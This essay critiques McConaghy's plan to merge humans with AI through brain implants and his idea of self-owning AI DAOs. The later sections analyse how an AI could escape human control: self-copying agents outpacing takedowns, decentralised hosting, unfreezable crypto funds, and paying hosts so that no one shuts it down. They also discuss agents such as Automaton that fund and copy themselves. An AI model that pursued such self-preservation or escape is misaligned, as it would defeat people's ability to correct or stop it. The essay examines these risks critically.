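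McConaghy's rule ties the co-processor's power to the bandwidth of the link. The power should instead depend on how much the brain can check, which might hardly grow at all.

The brain might not have to do all the checking. Once the person and a weak co-processor work as one, the pair could supervise a slightly stronger co-processor, then the enlarged pair a stronger one still. This is probably the best reading of "start with 1x". Working in stages makes each step easier, but mistakes can accumulate. Reaching a thousand times the brain's power takes about ten doublings. If the person's values had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each doubling, they would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving all ten. At 99 per cent per doubling, the chance would be 90 per cent. Nobody has data to estimate the real figure.

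### Rutt's two objections

Rutt put two objections directly to McConaghy. The first was that an ASI might use a BCI to hack people. A hostile AI that has only words and pictures must persuade its victim, but one that can stimulate neurons might make the victim do anything.

McConaghy replied that the brain would have a much faster connection to its co-processor than the co-processor had to the outside world. As long as the co-processor really was part of the person, it would make no sense to say it was hacking them. He conceded that it might only pretend to be part of them, and might fool the brain.

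The difference in bandwidth gives little protection, because an attacker doesn't need much bandwidth. A short piece of malicious code can take over a computer that handles billions of times as much data. Rutt also expected people's co-processors to be in constant contact, booking lunches and moving doctors' appointments, and thought that something hostile might emerge from this traffic. McConaghy is poorly placed to dismiss the danger, because he rejects secure cages for AI on the grounds that humans are gullible and will let the AI out, yet his own plan wires the same humans to the outside world.

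Rutt's other objection was that AIs tied to brains might fall far behind AIs that are not. McConaghy's approach would then have brought only the weaker AIs under control. McConaghy accepted this as a real risk and said it was an open question whether humans would have a chance. He hoped humans would start with more resources, and he agreed when Rutt suggested that human-machine teams might stay ahead for a while.

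### The lesson of chess teams

Rutt took that suggestion from chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Rutt said that for about 18 years afterwards a human working with a computer, a team called a centaur, could still beat any computer alone. McConaghy saw the same pattern in chip design, where 10 or 20 engineers with good software can finish a chip with 20 billion transistors in three months. The engineers know things about the world that nobody has told the software, and they hold the password that releases the $50 million to manufacture the chip.

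The advantage in chess didn't last. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says the best humans stopped being a meaningful match for engines in about 2005, but still describes centaurs as a new kind of player who researches openings with the machine. Edwards, who played in the correspondence world final, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that the later engines built on neural networks changed everything. Nearly all top correspondence games now end in draws, which leaves the human very little to add.

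Correspondence chess also suits the human partner unusually well, because it allows days to think about each move. In a contest where moves take milliseconds, waiting for the human would lose the game. Rutt allowed for this when he said that 18 years might shrink to 1.8 at computer speed.

The chess comparison isn't entirely fair to McConaghy. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a human's wider knowledge counts for less there than it would in business or politics, where the advantage might last longer. A centaur is also a person using a separate program, whereas McConaghy imagines the two merged into one mind. But his argument requires the advantage to last as AI improves, and the best-known example of human-machine teamwork suggests it wouldn't.

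### Whether humans can rely on owning the resources

McConaghy also replied that humans control all the resources today, so people with co-processors would start with more than a newly built AI. He didn't expect this to last, because people would hand resources over to AIs or AIs would take them.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge, who writes about AI and neuroscience, considers whether humans could live comfortably as the owners of an economy that AIs run, as some people expect. Millidge thinks this is possible but will not happen by default if AIs compete, even if humans own everything at the start. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected to a comparison to the aristocracy, which lost its dominance as industry grew. The commenter said that aristocrats were individuals, and that many gained personally from the changes or became industrialists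 themselves.

Both points matter for bci/acc, although neither was aimed at it. If the commenter is right, many people could do well out of AI without an implant, but as a group they might still lose the control McConaghy wants to keep. Millidge's argument weakens McConaghy's case less than the case for relying on ownership alone, because McConaghy wants resources only to buy time while people upgrade.

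The larger problem is that the humans who own the resources are spending them on independent AIs. McConaghy himself told Rutt that Meta was buying 350,000 of Nvidia's best chips, which are used to train such AIs. People with implants would have to compete for resources with the companies that build their AI rivals.

### Control costs speed

McConaghy's plan still faces the trade-off behind these replies. When more decisions have to pass through the brain, the brain can better protect its owner's values, but the whole system becomes slower.

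Keeping part of a merged person's thinking in the brain can severely limit how much faster they become, a limit that an independent AI does not face. Under Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, if a fraction *f* of a job has to run at the old speed, the whole job can speed up by at most 1/*f*, however fast the rest becomes. If 10 per cent of a person's thinking still has to happen in the brain, the merged person can be at most ten times faster than before. To be a thousand times faster, they can leave no more than 0.1 per cent to the brain.

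The owner could let the brain set goals and leave everything else to the co-processor. That would be fast, but getting the co-processor to do what the owner intends would then be much the same problem a company faces with an AI it has trained. Competition would push people toward this arrangement, since those who loosened the brain's control would outperform those who kept it tight. McConaghy relies on market demand for performance to spread the technology, but that demand would also gradually weaken the safeguard the brain's control provides.

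Rutt reassured McConaghy that the worse technology sometimes wins. VHS beat Betamax, a better videotape format, partly because a VHS tape could hold a whole film about a year before a Betamax tape could, just as video rental shops were opening. Merged humans might likewise survive without being the fastest minds, particularly if many of them worked together. But VHS won because it met a need first, and in this case AI has the head start, since it already has users and almost nobody has an implant.

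### Who wakes up on the chip

McConaghy's plan ends with a 90-year-old who disconnects a dying brain and carries on in silicon. The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued against this kind of hope, most fully in *Artificial You* (2019), though her targets were other advocates of merging, among them Musk and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. People who expect to survive such a move usually assume that a person is a pattern of information that could run on any suitable hardware. Schneider objects that a pattern can have copies. If two copies ran at once, they could not both be the same person, so having the right pattern can't be enough to make something that person. Even if the pattern view is correct, an enhancement that changes the pattern drastically might replace the person. She adds that nobody knows whether silicon can be conscious.

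The usual answer is a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that does exactly the same job, then another, until none of the original neurons remain. The person notices nothing at any stage, and it seems arbitrary to pick one neuron as the point where they died.

Even if that answer works, McConaghy can't easily use it, because his plan builds a second system next to the brain instead of replacing the brain bit by bit. The brain keeps working until somebody disconnects it. Suppose doctors then save the brain, and an old man wakes up in bed with his memories and his fear of dying, while the machine beside him says that it is him. Most people would say the man in the bed is the original. If so, he would also have been the original if the doctors had failed, and he would now be dead.

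McConaghy's comparison with a clipped fingernail relies on the brain supplying only about a thousandth of the total computing power by then. But size is a poor measure of what matters if that thousandth is the part that feels. Better evidence for his view comes from surgery for severe epilepsy, in which surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain and the child remains recognisably the same person. People can therefore survive losing a large part of the brain, although these children keep living brain tissue, which everyone agrees can support a mind.

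Schneider's objection weakens McConaghy's promise to individuals more than his hopes for the species. McConaghy told Rutt that he wants some of the minds of the far future to have a human history. That could happen even if everyone who unplugged their brain died, as long as what carried on had inherited their values. He also says that anyone who wishes can remain biological, but a person deciding whether to unplug would surely want to know whether they would survive.

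### Whose values survive

Even if the mechanism worked perfectly, it would align each co-processor with its owner, including owners who are cruel. By this standard, merging a dictator with AI would count as a success. As a safeguard, McConaghy wants a good part of humanity to have the technology, and many enhanced people might keep one another in check. But if only a few people could afford it at first, only their values would survive.

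BCIs could also let other people interfere with an owner's values. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* treats neural sensing and stimulation as threats to mental privacy, people's control over their own minds and the continuity of the self. McConaghy worries about governments spying through technology companies, and about criminals and jealous lovers. A dictatorship would gain the most, because today it can punish what people say and do but has to guess what they think. If everyone had an implant, it could look for disloyal thoughts, punish them with pain or fear, and perhaps eventually prevent them. Wider adoption would make implants more useful for this purpose, so the problem is more pressing for McConaghy than for a company that treats a few thousand patients.

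McConaghy's answer is that users should hold the keys to their own neural data, and by 2025 this had become part of his plan for merging with AI. The announcement of his talk in CoinDesk's *Humanity's Only Hope* (2025) says the interface "must leverage blockchain". Keys would help against a company that wanted to sell its customers' brain recordings, or a thief who stole them from a server. They would help much less against a government that could imprison people until they handed over the key, or an employer who made access a condition of the job. The device also has to process the signals in readable form at some point, so whoever writes its software may not need the key.

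Keys are also better suited to money than to minds. Someone who loses a Bitcoin key loses their savings, but someone who did most of their thinking on an encrypted co-processor might lose most of themselves. People notice when a thief empties their account, but they might not notice a co-processor slowly changing what they want, and they would then use their own key to approve the next change.

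## Whether AI DAOs are realistic

McConaghy's belief that nobody could unplug a superintelligence grew out of his 2016 argument that an AI could own money and run itself.

The argument starts from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and transfer money. McConaghy explained them to Rutt in 2019 (The Jim Rutt Show, *Transcript of Episode 13*). Amazon can switch off its website because the code runs on Amazon's servers, but a smart contract runs on thousands of computers with different owners and keeps running if any one drops out. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) uses smart contracts to manage its rules and funds. Its members usually hold tokens, which work rather like voting shares, and the contract carries out what they vote for.

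McConaghy reasoned that an AI DAO could own money and decide what to do with it, whereas an AI alone owns nothing and a DAO alone needs people to make its decisions. He predicted that the first AI billionaire was coming.

### Three designs and the ArtDAO

In the simplest of McConaghy's three designs, AI sits at the edges of the smart contract. A token holder in an ordinary DAO lets a program vote for them. The program could start by voting yes to everything, then vote at random, then use a simple statistical rule, and eventually become a neural network.

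AI can also be at the centre, making it the organisation itself. It takes in information, decides, acts and pays for its own further computation, all on decentralised computers. The last design is a swarm of simple agents that are not intelligent individually but might be collectively, through their interactions. McConaghy described one in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260*, from October 2024. A thousand smart contracts would run on Ethereum, a blockchain built for such programs, and each would pay the network's fees. Contracts that ran out of money would stop, and those that earned enough would copy themselves.

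His worked example from 2016 is the ArtDAO:

1. An AI art engine generates an image.
2. The ArtDAO records its claim to the image on a blockchain, using a service called ascribe.
3. It issues a number of editions, as a photographer does with prints.
4. It offers them on an online marketplace.
5. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency, which goes to the ArtDAO, and receive the rights to resell and display the work.
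6. It makes more art, sells it and gets richer.

McConaghy founded ascribe, so the recipe also advertised his product. In a more elaborate version, people bet on which art program will earn the most over the next two months, and the ArtDAO hires the winner. That version still relies on human judgement for its most important decision, which program to hire.

McConaghy presents AI DAOs as both a benefit and a danger. P2P Foundation's *Nature 2.0* quotes his hopeful scenario, in which a self-driving car owns itself, charges fares, pays for fuel and repairs, and sends its profit to a fund that gives everybody an equal income. Rivers and forests could have legal rights, wallets and AI to manage them. But he calls AI DAOs "a double-edged sword" because people might hand control to the machines by accident.

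The hopeful version depends on the cars continuing to pay into the income fund. If people can force them to pay, the cars don't really own themselves, and if nobody can, the payments depend on what their software happens to do. Competition among many self-owning cars would also probably push fares down until passengers got cheap rides but little profit remained for the fund.

For the dangerous scenario to happen, an AI DAO has to do more than hold a wallet: it has to run on computers that nobody can shut off, survive attacks and human intervention, earn enough to cover its expenses without people directing it, and keep what it earns.

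### Running beyond anyone's reach

Blockchains are reliable because many computers repeat the same work, which also makes running AI on them extremely expensive. McConaghy told Rutt that a ledger might have 10,000 copies around the world. If 10,000 computers each repeat a calculation that costs one cent, the total is $100. When Rutt asked him in 2019 where a large neural network would run, McConaghy conceded that putting one of any real size directly on a blockchain wasn't very feasible.

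AI DAOs would also have difficulty keeping secrets. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that blockchains don't keep data confidential by themselves. If an ArtDAO stored its art engine on an ordinary public blockchain, any competitor could copy it.

McConaghy's recipe avoids the cost by renting computers elsewhere, either from Amazon's cloud service or through Golem, a network on which many owners rent out spare computing power. Amazon can close an account whenever it likes. Golem is better because an ArtDAO that lost one machine could move to another. But the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose SingularityNET project joined its token with Ocean's, said in the 2024 interview that most AI developers can't manage their own servers and would rather pay somebody to host their programs. SingularityNET and another partner, Fetch, were therefore buying their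 own servers. Developers could still host elsewhere, but if the agents all end up in the same few buildings, a decentralised network gives them little protection.

Secure hardware solves part of the problem. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes chips that let an agent generate and seal its own cryptographic keys, so that even the person who launched it cannot extract them or sign as the agent. This protects an agent's money from its maker, but the owner of the building that houses the hardware can still cut the power.

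An agent could get around this by copying itself. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out four levels of independence. An agent at the first level needs a human sponsor. At the second it pays its own way, but anyone who shuts down its server stops it, however rich it is. At the third it rents new servers and copies itself onto them, and at the fourth it can also rewrite its methods as conditions change. Copying keeps a family of agents going when

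λ_spawn > λ_takedown

that is, when new copies appear faster than people remove old ones.

This is a better basis for McConaghy's claim than putting the AI on a blockchain, because every copy can run on an ordinary server. But the inequality protects the agent only if its copies fail separately. If a thousand copies on separate servers all use one company's model, that company can stop them all within hours. Agents that use models anyone can download would avoid this weakness, though they would still need people willing to rent them powerful chips.

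### Surviving attack and intervention

The best-known test of whether a DAO can survive without human help was an investment fund called The DAO, launched in 2016, whose token holders would vote on which projects to support. McConaghy put the amount it raised at $150 million. The law professor Kolber, in *How Blockchains Increase Artificial Responsibility*, gives $160 million and says that an attacker drained more than $50 million through a flaw in the code. The contract paid out a withdrawal before recording it, so the attacker's program could withdraw the same money repeatedly.

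The DAO had no manager who could freeze the account, so most of the people running Ethereum agreed to adopt new software that returned the funds. A minority thought the code should stand whatever it did, and kept using the old version of the blockchain. The episode counts against McConaghy's argument in two ways, because the flaw nearly ruined the organisation and people then overruled a contract that was supposed to be beyond their control.

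Kolber doubts that such a rescue will always be possible, because a large community doesn't easily agree to rewrite its records. Writing about blockchains in general, he argues that people should worry more about whether they can take back control of a machine than about how intelligent it is. A DAO that ran a hotel could lock guests out of their rooms without any intelligence. This argument supports McConaghy's warning but doesn't depend on a superintelligence.

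McConaghy replied in 2019 that DAOs resemble living things and that attacks make them stronger. He gave Bitcoin as an example because he knew of no major hack after 2013, and in 2024 he compared cryptocurrency to a cockroach that nobody can get rid of. But by his own account, people repaired Bitcoin after each attack. Developers were still repairing it in September 2018, when they patched a flaw that could have let miners create extra bitcoins. Bitcoin's record shows that a system can last when thousands of people want to maintain it, but not that it can survive against their wishes.

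Maintenance also creates a dilemma for anyone who wants an independent DAO. In 2019, any three of five keyholders could change much of Ocean's software. McConaghy planned to give up this power gradually and finally remove the keys, after which only a community-wide switch to new software could change anything. In his later slides, he calls every contract "sovereign" provided it has no governance. But removing the keyholders to free a DAO from human control also means that its mistakes can't be fixed without such a switch. An AI could hold the key and repair its own code, but an attacker could then change the code just by fooling the AI.

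DAOs with human members have a discouraging record too. In *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, Weiss (2026) quotes the investor Ali Yahya, who concluded after ten years of experiments that "direct democracy is a bad idea". A member's voting power usually depends on how many tokens they own, so a few large holders can decide the result. This creates an opportunity for McConaghy's simplest design, because an AI with enough money could buy the votes and wouldn't have to hack a DAO or persuade its members. Wealthy people could outbid it, at least until it became richer than they were.

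### Earning without people

The closest thing to an ArtDAO is Botto, an AI artist that has made millions selling its work as NFTs, according to Weiss. Five years before Botto launched in 2021, McConaghy correctly predicted that people would pay a lot of money for art made by a machine. But a DAO of human members manages Botto. They vote on which images to sell, and their votes also train the system's taste.

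Botto's success may be hard to repeat. Buyers get both a picture and a piece of an unusual story, and the story won't be unusual once there are many self-employed AI artists. Anybody can now generate attractive images for almost nothing. The last step of the ArtDAO recipe, in which the DAO repeats the process and grows wealthier, assumes that buyers won't tire of the product or make their own.

Other agents have earned money with less human help. Qu and colleagues mention one that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, comes close to McConaghy's swarm. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* reports that Spore.fun's agents hold their own wallets, issue cryptocurrency tokens to pay their costs, and breed successors, and that some lines have died out while others have survived. Qu and colleagues observe that agents of this kind mostly depend on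 a single source of income, the sale of joke currencies, so one change in a platform's rules could ruin them. Their income comes from speculators rather than customers who need something done.

Rutt doubted that a swarm of simple agents would ever achieve much. He had worked on and off with evolutionary computing for almost 30 years and found emergence, the appearance of complex behaviour from simple parts, very hard to understand even in toy systems. He warned that incentives alone might produce nothing more than ants running around spilled sugar. McConaghy answered that incentives are what decentralised systems do best, since Bitcoin grew from one small team's code into an enormous network by paying people to run it. Bitcoin's growth is good evidence that incentives can get people to supply computers, but not that simple agents will become intelligent.

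The doubt that AI is competent enough to earn a living has weakened but not disappeared. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues still thought it difficult for an agent to fund itself reliably, citing a very low score on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues introduced this test in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, and the best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent at high effort.

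The effect on an agent's finances is large. It can support itself when

E[R] ≥ C_op

where E[R] is its expected revenue and C_op its operating cost, including the cost of failed attempts. Suppose a client pays $200 for acceptable work and nothing otherwise. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the agent breaks even only if each attempt costs no more than $5. At 41.3 per cent, it can spend almost $83.

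Agents tested for the index are given a project, whereas a freelancer has to find clients, win their trust and get paid. An agent that disappointed nearly six clients in ten would soon have terrible reviews. It would also compete with companies that use the same models and have staff to catch the mistakes. In McConaghy's favour, a self-owning agent has no shareholders to pay. It also needs only one profitable niche, as Qu and colleagues argue against sceptics, and this seems right. Whether such an agent can make a modest living now depends as much on costs and customers as on competence, but becoming a billionaire would be much harder.

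### Owning property

McConaghy thought that blockchains give AI the resources it lacks because a smart contract can control cryptocurrency without a bank's permission or proof of identity. But controlling cryptocurrency isn't the same as legally owning it. Qu and colleagues say that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and that courts generally look for a developer, deployer or operator to hold responsible.

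Copyright law is an obstacle for the ArtDAO. McConaghy acknowledged in 2016 that an AI could not hold copyright, but he thought the law was changing and pointed to a European proposal to treat robots as "electronic persons". European lawmakers never adopted the proposal. In March 2025 a US appeals court confirmed that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. An ArtDAO could still sell a token linked to its picture, but it couldn't use copyright to stop people from copying the picture.

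Wyoming has let DAOs with human members register as limited liability companies since 2021, and it allows algorithms to manage them. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up such a company, put software in charge and then resign, leaving a legal entity with no human members. Other lawyers dispute this. Even if Bayern is right, an AI would have the use of a company but not rights of its own.

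Legal status also gives courts something to act against. In 2023 a US federal court treated Ooki DAO, which ran a trading service, as a "person" that regulators could sue. The court fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to close. Qu and colleagues suggest giving agents a limited legal identity so that courts could freeze their funds or make them carry insurance. They would also keep the people who profit from an agent liable, since otherwise anyone could blame their software.

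McConaghy's examples from nature add little support to his argument. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, but human guardians speak for it. He also cited a bill of rights for Lake Erie. Voters in the city of Toledo passed it in 2019, though he credited it to the state of Ohio, and a federal judge struck it down a year later.

An AI that ignored the law might not need legal ownership, provided nobody could take its money. No company can freeze ether, Ethereum's own currency. But many agents use stablecoins, tokens that companies keep equal in value to the dollar, and the largest issuers can freeze them at any address. McConaghy expected the tax authorities to take an interest in a rich ArtDAO and thought this might push governments to recognise AIs as people. Governments seem more likely to tax the marketplace or the buyers, who are much easier to find.

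### The dispute over Automaton

In February 2026, a developer who uses the name Sigil announced Conway Research's *Automaton*, an agent that was supposed to do nearly everything McConaghy had described. It creates its own Ethereum wallet, looks for paid work, edits its own code and pays for the computer it runs on. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less urgent tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. If it does well, it rents another computer, gives a copy of itself some money and writes the copy's first instructions. Its three fixed laws are never to harm anyone, to earn its living honestly and never to deceive.

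A person still starts the program, gives it a name and its first instructions, and can top up its account with a simple command, although Conway Research calls it the first AI that can earn its own existence "without needing a human". It also relies on Conway's own cloud service, for which Sigil was buying the servers, and on models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Its design includes features of the highest level on Qu and colleagues' scale, but Conway Research's description contains no earnings figures, so there is no evidence that it has reached the second level.

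Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, replied to Sigil on 19 February, "Bro, this is wrong." He objected to lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AI, meaning that AI would act for longer, and with larger consequences, before people could correct it. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports that he thought autonomous AI agents now mostly produce "slop", and that as AI becomes powerful they will raise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". He added that Ethereum was meant to free people.

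His other objection, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, was that supposedly sovereign agents depend on centralised model providers, so giving one a wallet doesn't make its intelligence independent.

Dependence on a few companies suggests that Automaton isn't what Sigil says it is, whereas feedback distance is a reason not to build a system that does fit Sigil's description. A developer could answer the first objection by switching to a downloadable model on scattered servers, but that would make the second more serious.

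Buterin was answering Sigil, but both objections also apply to McConaghy's arguments. The first applies to his ArtDAO whenever it rents its intelligence from a company. The second is consistent with his prediction, since he also thinks AI DAOs could take control away from people, but it is a reason not to build them, and he has spent years building the infrastructure they would use. In 2019 he described blockchains as public utilities that could serve human goals more cheaply than governments do, so he could say that the same infrastructure has many other uses. That is a fair defence of Ocean's data markets, but a weaker one of agents designed to survive without human approval.

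COAI Research's *Position*, also a response to Automaton, criticises it for tying an agent's survival to its income. An agent about to run out of money has a strong reason to interpret "never harm" in its own favour. COAI Research accepts that current versions are probably too weak to do serious damage. The criticism applies even more directly to McConaghy's swarm, where agents that earn more leave more copies. If fraud pays better than honest work, fraudulent agents will gradually fill the swarm, even if nobody designed an agent to commit fraud.

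Someone may build an AI DAO even if there are strong reasons not to. Qu and colleagues note that some developers want profit, others want to run an experiment, and anonymous developers have little to fear from the law. They expect regulation and control by cloud companies to make independent agents rarer but not to prevent them. McConaghy's prediction looks reasonable on the narrower question of whether anyone will build such agents. Small agents that pay some of their own bills already exist, and more durable ones will probably follow.

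### Whether anyone could unplug an ASI

In his slides, McConaghy extends his argument from small agents to superintelligence. He argues that a superintelligence is smart, so it is decentralised, so nobody can unplug it. He therefore rejects the off switch and proposes bci/acc instead. But being smart doesn't make a system decentralised. The most capable AI systems today still run in data centres that their owners can shut down.

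Bitcoin is also a poor model for how a superintelligence would spread. An ordinary home computer can run a full copy of Bitcoin's software, so copies are widespread. An early superintelligence would probably need large numbers of specialised chips, which relatively few organisations own and which use enough electricity to be noticed. It could break into many data centres or trick people into hosting it, but it wouldn't need a blockchain to do either. Blockchains would add money that is hard to seize and a way to pay accomplices who don't know whom they are working for. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining the two technologies, and treat how realistic they are as a research question.

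McConaghy's claim is therefore plausible for an ASI that has already escaped but much weaker for one that hasn't. Before it escapes, people can limit its access to money, servers and its own code, and they can turn it off. He gives no reason to think this period must be too short for them to do so.

McConaghy could make a better argument from incentives. Bitcoin is still running partly because many people profit from running it. Ethereum's users agreed to undo the theft from The DAO when many of them had money at stake and few people supported the attacker. An AI that paid thousands of people to host it, and did useful work for millions more, would be far harder to get rid of. Each host would lose income by shutting down its copy, and would have little reason to do so while the others kept theirs running.
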